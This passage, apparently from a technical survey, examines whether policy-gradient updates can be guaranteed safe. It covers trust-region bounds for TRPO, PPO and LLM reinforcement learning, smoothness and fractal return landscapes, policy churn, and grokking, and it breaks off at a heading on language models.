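The proof does not depend on how the policy is parameterized, so it covers lookup tables and networks with discontinuous outputs, and no gradient has to exist. It assumes that the advantages are bounded and known exactly, and that the divergence between the old and new policies is small in every state. In place of the smoothness constant L, the bound has 4εγ/(1 − γ)², which depends on the task and the horizon but not on the network.

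Developers, however, change parameters, so they need a parameter change that keeps α small. Finding one in advance requires a smoothness assumption. Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, TRPO, limits the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_old/π_new) under the old policy. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence is enough to keep α small. To choose a step d, TRPO approximates the divergence by ½dᵀFd, where F is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives at the old parameters.

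This approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a policy chooses an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.0001. The second derivative of the divergence is also about 0.0001, so under the approximation, a limit of 0.01 allows θ to rise by 14. That step would raise the probability to 0.99 and the true divergence to 4.9, almost 500 times the limit. TRPO therefore follows the calculation with a line search, which shortens the step if it exceeds the limit on the recorded states. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny parameter change can switch experts, and no quadratic approximation is reliable across the switch.

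### What TRPO and PPO do in practice

TRPO as implemented departs from the theorem. Schulman and colleagues found the theoretical penalty too large to be practical and replaced it with a fixed limit of 0.01 on the divergence. They applied the limit to the average over visited states, because constraining every state separately would be unmanageable, and they ignored errors in the estimated advantages. They could test the maximum-divergence version only on a pole-balancing task with six parameters, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the averaged version but behaved similarly.

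Even if a limit of 0.01 held in every state, the penalty with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 would be 198. The identity alone shows that no update can lose more than 100, so this bound is vacuous.

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, tried to justify the average by proving a bound whose penalty is

2γε′/(1 − γ)² × average total variation

where ε′ is the size of the new policy's average advantage in the state where that is largest. A maximum over states therefore remains. The bound limits the loss from one TRPO update to √(2δ)γε′/(1 − γ)², where δ is the limit on average KL divergence. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1 that is 1,400, again far above 100. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) relies on a guarantee of the same kind.

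Achiam's proposed algorithm replaces ε′ with the fixed ε, which is easier to handle. But S is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the average total variation, and the penalty is then γ/(1 − γ) times that maximum, or 99 times at γ = 0.99. For any γ above 0.5, the penalty is larger than S can be, so the old policy always scores best and the algorithm is safe because it never changes the policy.

PPO, published in 2017, is simpler than TRPO and became the standard method for language models. It takes the ratio r = π_new/π_old for each recorded action and maximises the average of

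min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" limits r to the stated range. If an action has a positive advantage, raising r above 1.2 brings no further benefit, and if it has a negative advantage, neither does lowering r below 0.8. This removes an incentive to move further, but it doesn't stop updates for other actions from pushing r outside the range.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, used simulated robots to test how closely both methods follow their theory. Standard implementations estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. These estimates were poor matches for a gradient computed from ten million pairs and sometimes pointed the wrong way. On a walking task, the networks that estimated V were off by about 50%. The surrogate tracked the true reward early in training, but later in training, steps that raised the surrogate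 often lowered the reward. With far more data, TRPO's steps matched the true reward much better, while PPO's still tended to lower it. The agents nevertheless improved over training as a whole.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) attributes most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code rather than to clipping. The algorithms' success is therefore weak evidence for the theorem that inspired them.

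### Long answers make the bound vacuous

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to language models. A response has T tokens and earns one undiscounted reward between 0 and 1 at the end. The sum of t is now T(T − 1)/2, so the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α². In the two-token example, this bound is 0.04 and the true error is 0.01.

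If the KL divergence is at most δ at every token, the limit becomes T(T − 1)δ. For T = 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. The limit falls below 1 only if δ is less than about 0.00000006.

Some divergence exists even before the first update. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, these rounding differences can also change which experts the model uses. The "old policy" in the bound is the one that generated the responses, so these differences count towards α.

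Li and colleagues tighten the bound by treating the error at each token t as the product of the new policy's average advantage, which is at most 2α, and the shift in contexts, meaning how much the distribution of preceding text has changed. The classical proof bounds this shift by αt, which can exceed 1 even though a total variation cannot. Capping the shift at 1 tightens the bound. Adding up the KL divergence over the preceding tokens and then converting the total to a total variation tightens it further, because the shift then grows only with the square root of t. The tightest version uses the divergence of the whole response.

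| Limit on the surrogate's error, T = 4,096 | From KL alone | With total variation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Context shift capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| KL added up over preceding tokens | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence of the whole response | 8.2 | 4.1 |

All entries assume a maximum per-token KL of 0.0001, and the last row also assumes a whole-response KL of 0.01. The right-hand column also assumes a maximum total variation of 0.005 per token and, in the last row, a total variation of 0.05 for the whole response. A fifth bound replaces one of the maxima with the average divergence at each position. It equals the bound in the third row in the worst case, but is tighter when the divergence is concentrated at a few tokens.

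Li and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but the best entry is four times the maximum reward. With the same divergences, the last bound equals T/1,000, so it is below 1 only for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens. For 4,096 tokens, it would be 0.82 if the maximum per-token total variation were 0.001 instead of 0.005. The guarantee also requires the per-token limit to hold in every context the model can reach and the surrogate gain to exceed the bound.

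The simple limit on a judge's average label, described earlier, works better for bounding harm. If the total variation over whole responses is 0.05, the average reward can change by at most 0.05. This limit doesn't require a maximum over contexts, and we can use sampled responses to estimate the whole-response KL divergence, which bounds the total variation. But we can't use it to show that an update is an improvement.

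### Why averages and clipping do not enforce the limit

The average divergence can be small even when the divergence in some contexts is large. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which the KL divergence is 1 in a single context, which occurs with probability p, and 0 in all others. The average is then p, while the maximum is 1 however small p is. If p is one in a million, a developer will rarely sample that context. This matters for a safety guarantee because that context might be the one request on which the new model behaves dangerously.

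*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves an improvement bound that uses an average. Let D be the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound subtracts a penalty of 4D from the surrogate gain. But that gain can never exceed 2D, because the average of |r − 1| at a token is twice its total variation. The bound is therefore negative whenever the policy changes, so it can limit a loss but cannot guarantee an improvement.

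PPO's clipping doesn't enforce the maximum either, because it uses only the sampled token's probability ratio. Qi and colleagues give two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO clips, though the probability rose by only about 0.01. Cutting another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO doesn't clip, though the total variation is at least 0.19.

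Clipping is also one-sided. If a token has a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1, PPO leaves the ratio unclipped, and the gradient can be enormous. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a ratio of about 900, which arises when a token has probability 0.001 at generation and 0.9 in training. They state the two probabilities the other way round, which by their own definition gives a ratio of about 0.0011, and PPO would clip that ratio if the advantage were negative.

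### What masking whole responses adds

Li and colleagues drop any response in which the KL divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold at even one token. They compute the divergence over the full vocabulary from stored outputs, so it does not depend on which token the model sampled. Dropping these responses keeps them from distorting the gradient, but it does not reduce the distance between the policies, which is what the bound concerns.

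As they acknowledge, masking cannot restore the theorem's guarantee. The bound applies only if the limit holds in every reachable context, and masking removes a response only when the limit has failed in one. They suggest keeping the acceptance rate above 70% as a diagnostic, but at 70%, three in ten responses already violate the limit.

Accepting every sampled response would not prove the condition either. After 1,000 independent responses without a violation, up to about 0.3% of responses could still contain one, at 95% confidence. More samples lower that upper limit but never bring it to zero, and they don't measure how large the divergence is in the contexts they miss. The check also runs before the gradient step, so it doesn't cover the policy that the step produces.

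Li and colleagues give a version that drops the global condition. Its penalty includes the share of rejected responses and the whole-response total variation. This version also needs a bound on the surrogate's error over the accepted responses. If they accept a response only when the logarithm of every ratio is within τ of zero, that bound contains the factor e^(τT) − 1, which is about 59 for T = 4,096 tokens and τ = 0.001.

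Long responses have more chances to fail the test. If each token has a 0.01% chance of a violation, about 66% of 4,096-token responses pass, but only about 20% of 16,000-token responses do. Li and colleagues propose averaged criteria that reduce this bias but are less closely linked to the maximum.

Their experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. PPO clipping worsened the mismatch between generation and training, while masking kept it bounded and scores kept rising. The threshold was 0.05, 500 times the value in the table. At that threshold, the tightest bound for 4,096 tokens would be about 130, even if the total variation over the whole response were 0.05. The experiments support using masking to stabilise training, but they do not test the guarantee.

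### Rival methods from 2026

Qi and colleagues keep PPO's token-by-token approach but replace the ratio with an estimate of the divergence. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update when it would push a token's probability further from the old value and the estimated divergence already exceeds a threshold. The estimate that takes the least compute is the change in the sampled token's probability. It can only underestimate the total variation, so a token can pass even when the true total variation exceeds the threshold.

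An experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested whether a trust region matters at very low learning rates, using 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, as did one that measured distance from a recomputed policy instead of the one that generated the responses. DPPO remained stable. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of updates, those that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates kept training stable, but blocking only reductions above 0.8 did not. Rare, large changes therefore matter in practice, as the maximum in the theorem suggests.

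Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that changing an early token affects more of the response than changing a late one. Their method, CPPO, sets a stricter limit for early tokens and adds a budget for the average divergence so far. If a response has used up its budget, later tokens can diverge less. Their bound therefore multiplies the per-token limit by the smaller budget instead of by itself. With the settings for their post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, the penalty is an eighth of what a uniform limit would give, but it is still about 360,000 for an 8,000-token response.

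They compared CPPO with other methods on Qwen3 models, scoring each by its average accuracy on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO is a common variant of PPO that computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The two masking columns show results for Li and colleagues' method, with a limit on either the maximum or the average divergence in a response.

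| Best score during training, % | GRPO | Masking by maximum | Masking by average | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.91 | 25.21 | 26.87 | 28.19 | 31.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.89 | 9.72 | 11.70 | 10.90 | 12.78 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.96 | 26.73 | 27.98 | 28.89 | 31.11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.19 | 20.27 | 48.96 | 49.23 | 54.79 |

Randomly reassigning CPPO's limits to different positions lowered its scores, which supports the argument about early tokens. But masking by the maximum, the criterion closest to the theorem, did worst of the four trust-region methods on every model. Each score is also the method's best on the test problems during training, so all the scores are probably inflated.

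*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to a family of divergences that includes total variation and KL. The theorem still depends on the maximum over all states, while the algorithm clips sampled tokens. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best version weights a KL-type term by the token's probability under the old policy. It averaged 41.5% on four maths benchmarks and 59.7% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 39.0% and 53.8% for DPPO and 27.7% and 52.4% for GRPO.

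That version permits very large changes. With the published threshold of about 0.22, a token's probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.45 without clipping, because 0.05 × log 9 is only 0.11. The total variation in that context would be at least 0.4. For a 4,096-token response, the classical bound on the surrogate's error would then exceed five million.

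## Whether the return is a smooth function of the policy's parameters

Policy-divergence bounds limit how much the return can change when the policy changes by a given amount. But an update changes the parameters θ, so a developer would also want to know how the return J(θ) responds to them. If J is L-smooth, the descent lemma with its sign reversed implies that a step along the exact gradient of J raises the return whenever the learning rate is below 2/L.

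### Smoothing policies and the safe step size

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, calculate such an L. Their conditions concern log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to an action. They call a class of policies "smoothing" if three fixed numbers exist that hold in every state and for every setting of the parameters, on average over the policy's own actions:

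- ψ limits the length of the gradient of log π.
- κ limits the squared length of that gradient.
- ξ limits the curvature of log π, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian in absolute value.

If no reward exceeds R in size, the return is L-smooth with

L = R/(1 − γ)² × (2γψ²/(1 − γ) + κ + ξ)

With R = ψ = κ = ξ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket is 200 and L is 2,000,000. The step size with the largest guaranteed gain is 1/L, or 0.0000005. This step increases the return by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), which is 0.00000025 for a gradient of length 1. The return can range from −100 to 100.

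Real training has to estimate the gradient from sampled runs. Papini and colleagues allow for the estimation error by halving the step and collecting enough runs for the update to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the same constants and an estimated gradient of length 1, the better of their two estimators needs about 80 million long runs for one update. They acknowledge that the amount of data is a concern.

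The allowed steps are short partly because the proof's bound on curvature is loose. The expected reward at step t depends on t + 1 choices of action. Given everything that came before, the gradient of log π for each choice averages to zero, so gradients from different steps are uncorrelated and their average squared lengths add. The curvature of that expected reward is therefore at most R(t + 1)(κ + ξ). Discounting and summing over all steps gives a bound of R(κ + ξ)/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 in the example and allows steps 100 times longer than the proof's bound does.

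Papini and colleagues give the constants for two policies with a single layer of adjustable weights. One draws its action from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, and the weights set the mean. The other is a softmax policy, which turns weighted scores into probabilities at a fixed temperature τ. If σ = τ = 1 and the inputs to the weights have length at most 1, L is about 1.3 million for the normal policy and 8 million for the softmax policy. Halving σ or τ quadruples L for that policy.

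In a deep network the constants generally don't exist. Suppose a policy takes the first of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a and b are weights in successive layers. At a = 100 and b = 0, both actions have probability ½, and the gradient of log π has length 50 for each. So ψ is at least 50 and κ at least 2,500, which makes the formula's L at least about 5 billion, and L grows without limit as a increases. Limiting the weights would make the constants finite. Papini and colleagues also suggest estimating L from data. This gives up the theoretical guarantee, but they expect updates to remain safe in practice because the theory is so pessimistic.

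### Chaotic dynamics and fractal landscapes

The result of Papini and colleagues assumes nothing about the environment except bounded rewards. All the smoothness comes from the randomness of the actions, which is why L grows without limit as σ approaches zero. For a deterministic policy, whether the return is smooth depends on how the environment behaves. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that the return can be fractal in the policy's parameters.

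Two definitions are needed. If two runs of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, the gap after t steps is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means that small differences grow exponentially, as they do in chaotic systems. A function g is Hölder continuous at x with exponent α if, for some constant C and every y near x,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^α

With α = 1 this is a local version of Lipschitz continuity. If the largest valid α is below 1, the function has no finite slope at x.

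Discounting limits how much diverging runs can change the return. Suppose a parameter change of size δ opens a gap between the old and new runs that grows as δe^(λt). After about log(1/δ)/λ steps, the two runs have nothing in common. The discounted reward still to come is then proportional to γ raised to that number of steps, which equals δ^(−log γ/λ). Wang and colleagues prove that when λ exceeds −log γ, the return is Hölder continuous with exponent −log γ/λ, which is below 1.

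If gaps double every ten time steps, λ is about 0.069. With γ = 0.9, −log γ is 0.105, so discounting shrinks the gaps faster than they grow. With γ = 0.99, −log γ is 0.010, so the exponent, −log γ/λ, is 0.145. To halve the bound on the change in return, a developer would then have to make the parameter update about 120 times smaller.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on how smooth the return is. Wang and colleagues point out that the return can be smoother, since a constant reward gives a flat landscape however chaotic the system is. They also construct simple systems in which the return is no smoother than the bound guarantees.

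One test for smoothness at a given θ adds random noise of standard deviation s to the parameters and measures the variance of the return. If the return is Lipschitz there, the variance shrinks at least as fast as s², so a plot of log variance against log s has a slope of 2 or more. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated Hölder exponent was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. A simulated one-legged hopper also had a slope far below 2. Its return along the estimated gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 and extremely jagged at γ = 0.99.

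These tests used randomly chosen policies, not trained ones, and cut each run off after 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the return over a finite number of steps is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. But a gap that doubles every ten steps can grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, in 1,000 steps, so a smoothness constant may exist but be too large to be useful.

### Random actions smooth the landscape, at a price

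Policy-gradient training nevertheless often works on such systems. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) gave part of the reason, showing in experiments that more random policies had smoother landscapes. Wang, Herbert and Gao, who had earlier described the fractal landscapes, worked out the mathematics in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024). Mollification means smoothing a function by averaging it over nearby points. A policy that adds normally distributed noise to its actions optimises an average of this kind.

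The averaging follows the heat equation, with σ² as the time variable, and removes fine ripples first. It multiplies a ripple sin(kx) by e^(−k²σ²/2). For k = 100, noise of σ = 0.05 erases the ripple almost completely, while σ = 0.005 leaves 88% of it. Reducing the noise during training therefore brings the roughness back.

But the smoothed objective is a different function, and its highest point can be somewhere else. For example, averaging with σ = 0.1 lowers a peak of height 1 and width 0.01 on flat ground to about 0.04, so a broad hill of height 0.1 elsewhere is now higher.

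Wang and colleagues found both problems in experiments. They trained the hopper to stand at four noise levels, and training went well at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but not at 0.005 or 5. After successful training, the landscape around the policy was smooth even with the noise switched off, so a landscape that is rough at the start need not stay rough. In another task, a simulated quadrotor had to balance by giving both propellers equal thrust. Training started from the optimal policy but moved away from it after one epoch and never returned, because the noise had averaged away the narrow peak around that policy.

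A guarantee derived from smoothing thus applies to the noisy policy and no longer holds if the developer turns the noise off for deployment.

### What one update does to the return

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how single updates affect policies that control simulated robots. They saved 600 policies from training runs with PPO and two other common algorithms, TD3 and SAC. From each policy they made 1,000 updates, each on a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy without action noise. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

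The failures were sudden. In a walking task, the failing policy kept almost the same gait as a successful one until it misstepped and fell. Policies with equal average returns could differ greatly in how often this happened, so a high average return is weak evidence that the next update is safe.

Sampling error can make a landscape look rougher than it is. Ilyas and colleagues found that the reward landscape of a simulated humanoid looked very noisy with few samples and well behaved with many. Sampling error does not explain the failures here, since Rahn and colleagues fixed the starting state and used deterministic policies in a deterministic simulator. They describe the landscape as discontinuous, although a jump and a very steep slope would look the same in measurements at the scale of an update.

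On a larger scale, the landscape was surprisingly orderly. Rahn and colleagues mixed the parameters of two policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same training run, the return of the mixtures almost never collapsed, even if the policies were at least 100,000 updates apart. Policies from different runs often had regions of very low return between them. The team used this finding in a method that tries out an update, samples further updates that could follow it, and rejects it if the worst resulting returns are too low. Within 40 steps, the method made policies less prone to failure than ordinary training did, but it required many extra test runs.

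Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried an approach that needs less computation. They trained a network to predict the whole distribution of future rewards, then penalised heavy tails in it. The table compares this with ordinary PPO and with the rejection method of Rahn and colleagues.

| Standard deviation of the return after one update | PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalising heavy tails |
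|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by 75% in Walker2D but raised it by 56% in HalfCheetah, so neither method is reliable across tasks.

The training algorithm also affects how much disturbance a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far one can randomly shift a policy's parameters before half of the altered copies fail at the task. For evolution strategies, which test randomly altered copies of a policy and move towards the better ones, the distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times that for PPO, depending on the definition of failure. One would expect this difference, because evolution strategies average over parameters as noisy policies average over actions.

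### Policy churn

Robots choose actions from a continuous range, whereas an agent playing an Atari game picks one of at most 18. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one standard agent and 6% for another. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

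Most of this churn seems harmless. In Pong, the preferred action kept changing in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving, presumably often in states where the choice hardly matters. But if a policy always takes its preferred action, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 1 in any state where that action changes. A single change therefore makes a trust-region bound based on the maximum distance across states vacuous, even if the return stays the same.

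Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy updates combined with a network in which each update can affect the outputs for every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) likewise describes unexpected changes in outputs for states outside the training batch. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, churn dropped sharply when only a linear layer was trainable, and also when the algorithm widened the gap between the best action's value and the rest. They suggest that policies with random actions may change more smoothly, but one of their preliminary results hints at high churn in some agents with such policies too.

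### From physical control to text

A language model that samples its tokens cannot have a fractal return if its token probabilities are smooth in the parameters, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length make the expected reward a sum over finitely many responses. Mixture-of-experts routing breaks this smoothness condition. Wang and colleagues themselves cite proofs that the return is smooth when the number of states is finite.

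Small differences also grow differently in generated text than in a chaotic physical system. Two identical texts stay identical until a token differs. If an update shifts the next-token distribution by one ten-millionth in total variation at each token, sampling from the old and new models can be coupled so that they produce the same text in all but 0.04% of 4,096-token responses. In a physical system where gaps double every ten steps, a gap of one ten-millionth reaches full size in about 230 steps.

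For a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of T tokens, the argument used above to tighten Papini and colleagues' constant gives L = T(κ + ξ), which is 8,192 when κ = ξ = 1 and T = 4,096. This formula holds even if the model is an agent acting on a chaotic system, provided that the agent samples its actions and the system's response depends only on those actions. But it requires global values of κ and ξ, which deep networks don't have.

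Greedy decoding removes the smoothing that sampling provides, just as switching off the action noise does for a robot. Without that smoothing, policy churn is a closer comparison than chaos.

The quadrotor's problem can also occur in text generation. Suppose a model has only two possible one-token answers to each of two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. An update changes the probability of the safe answer from 0.51 to 0.49 on the first prompt and from 0.60 to 0.90 on the second. The average rate of safe answers rises from 55.5% to 69.5% under sampling but falls from 100% to 50% under greedy decoding.

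## Grokking: sudden generalisation after long training

A smoothness bound limits how much a network's behaviour can change in one update. Grokking is the best-known case of behaviour changing completely over many updates while the training loss hardly changes. The network fits its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get the new ones right.

### The original experiment

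In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what the symbols meant only from the equations. They trained it on half of all possible equations and used the other half to test whether it had learned the rule.

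The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations stayed at about 1%, little better than guessing, until roughly step 100,000. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so the usual practice of stopping when that loss starts to rise would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

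The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the possible equations in a related task, combining permutations of five objects. When the share was around 25–30%, each further cut of 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so five cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

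### The circuit behind modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b. The middle of the network multiplies these together to get the sum of the angles:

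cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network computes sin(w(a + b)) in a similar way. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

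When Nanda and colleagues removed all but five frequencies from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of those five raised it substantially.

Because they knew the circuit, they could define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden gain. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers. They trained the network on 30% of the possible sums, using the full training set at every step, and divided the run into three phases.

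| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The training loss was also flat during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, so neither of the standard loss curves showed that the network was replacing one way of answering with another. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on new inputs. Google's PAIR research group describes a similar case in which most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, and test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last few distracting connections.

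These measures are of limited use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues could compute them only once they knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Three explanations for the delay

One explanation is that the network's weights start too large. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted training and test loss against the weight norm, the overall length of the weight vector. Training loss was typically L-shaped, staying low at every norm above a certain value, while test loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data early but generalise only after weight decay has shrunk them. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

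A second explanation is that the network learns useful features late. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the fact that a network whose weights barely move behaves like a linear model:

output ≈ initial output + (initial gradient of the output) · (change in the weights)

In this "lazy" regime the network combines the features it started with. If those features suit the task poorly, it can fit the training data without learning the general rule, and it generalises only once the features change. Multiplying the output by a large factor α makes a network lazier, because smaller weight changes are enough to fit the data. In their experiments, raising α lengthened the delay before generalisation and lowering it made grokking disappear, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *A Theoretical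 Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the same two stages mathematically, as a fast phase of fitting followed by a slow drift to a better solution.

The third explanation is rounding. When the correct answer's score leads the others by m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). In the usual 32-bit format, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so once m passes about 16, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are both zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this Softmax Collapse and found that generalisation stopped when it set in. Networks tend to reach that point because, once every training answer is right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the scores, which leaves the answers unchanged. Raising m from 8 to 16, for example, cuts the loss about 3,000-fold.

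Prieto and colleagues tested this with two changes. Replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function let networks grok without weight decay, even as their weight norm rose. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores made them generalise without a long delay.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues best separates the three explanations. They trained a network with plain gradient descent, squared-error loss and no weight decay, which ruled out both softmax collapse and instability from Adam. The network still grokked, even though its weight norm rose during training, so neither shrinking weights nor softmax rounding is necessary. Of the three explanations, only late feature learning accounts for this result, though rounding still helps explain why networks trained with cross-entropy so often need weight decay.

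If this is right, a developer who estimates curvature during the lazy phase is measuring a nearly linear model, and the estimate may not hold once the features start to change.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that batch noise eventually moves the network out of a poor solution. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, so doubling the batch size could turn a wait of 1,000 steps into one of about a million. But Nanda and colleagues computed every gradient on the full training set, which leaves no batch noise, and their networks grokked anyway.

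### Slingshots: when loss spikes come first

Power and colleagues' original run used cross-entropy loss, Adam and no weight decay, and instability does seem to matter in that setup. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated it and found a cycle in which the norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off before growing again. The network's internal features changed quickly around the spikes and very little in between, and held-out accuracy often improved at the same time. Curvature along the update also peaked around the spikes. Without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only at the onset of these "slingshots". Thilak and colleagues say the cycle contradicts the assumptions of convergence proofs for adaptive optimizers. Those assumptions typically include L-smoothness.

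*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later traced the spikes to Softmax Collapse and removed them by computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, leaving the weights in 32-bit. The gradients for all candidate answers should add up to zero. After collapse, the correct answer's gradient is exactly zero while the others stay slightly positive, and this imbalance makes the last layer's weights and its inputs grow together. Eventually some example's lead falls back below the threshold and its gradient suddenly returns.

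Adam then turns a tiny gradient into a large step because its running average responds too late, as in the spikes that Bai and colleagues reproduced. Liu and colleagues estimate that the typical gradient before the spike is 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the returning gradient is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight moves by about 0.0004, up from 0.00001. The measured updates matched this estimate, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

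*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrote the formula so that the small term is never added to 1. The spikes disappeared, but grokking remained. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected version generalised faster and reached 100% test accuracy, against an average of 94% for the standard version. On a task that adds two squares modulo 97, without weight decay, one spike cut the standard version's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version reached 85%.

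Spikes can still help in some setups. Barron and colleagues explain that when a normalisation layer comes before the output and there is no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights, so later steps are smaller relative to them, much as if the learning rate had been lowered. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that clipping the gradient shrank the spikes and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it.

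Slingshots are therefore weaker evidence against L-smoothness than Thilak and colleagues suggest. The exact cross-entropy gradient does not drop to zero at m = 16. The descent lemma fails here largely because the computed gradient differs from the exact one by about one ten-millionth, and Adam magnifies that error. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not account for this error, even if its smoothness constant were correct.

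Barron and colleagues say such extreme confidence is uncommon in standard large-scale training. But Liu and colleagues found some in a 110-million-parameter language model, where about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a computed loss of exactly zero. Visible spikes are less likely in such training because the remaining tokens keep Adam's running averages from shrinking too far.

### Evidence from language models

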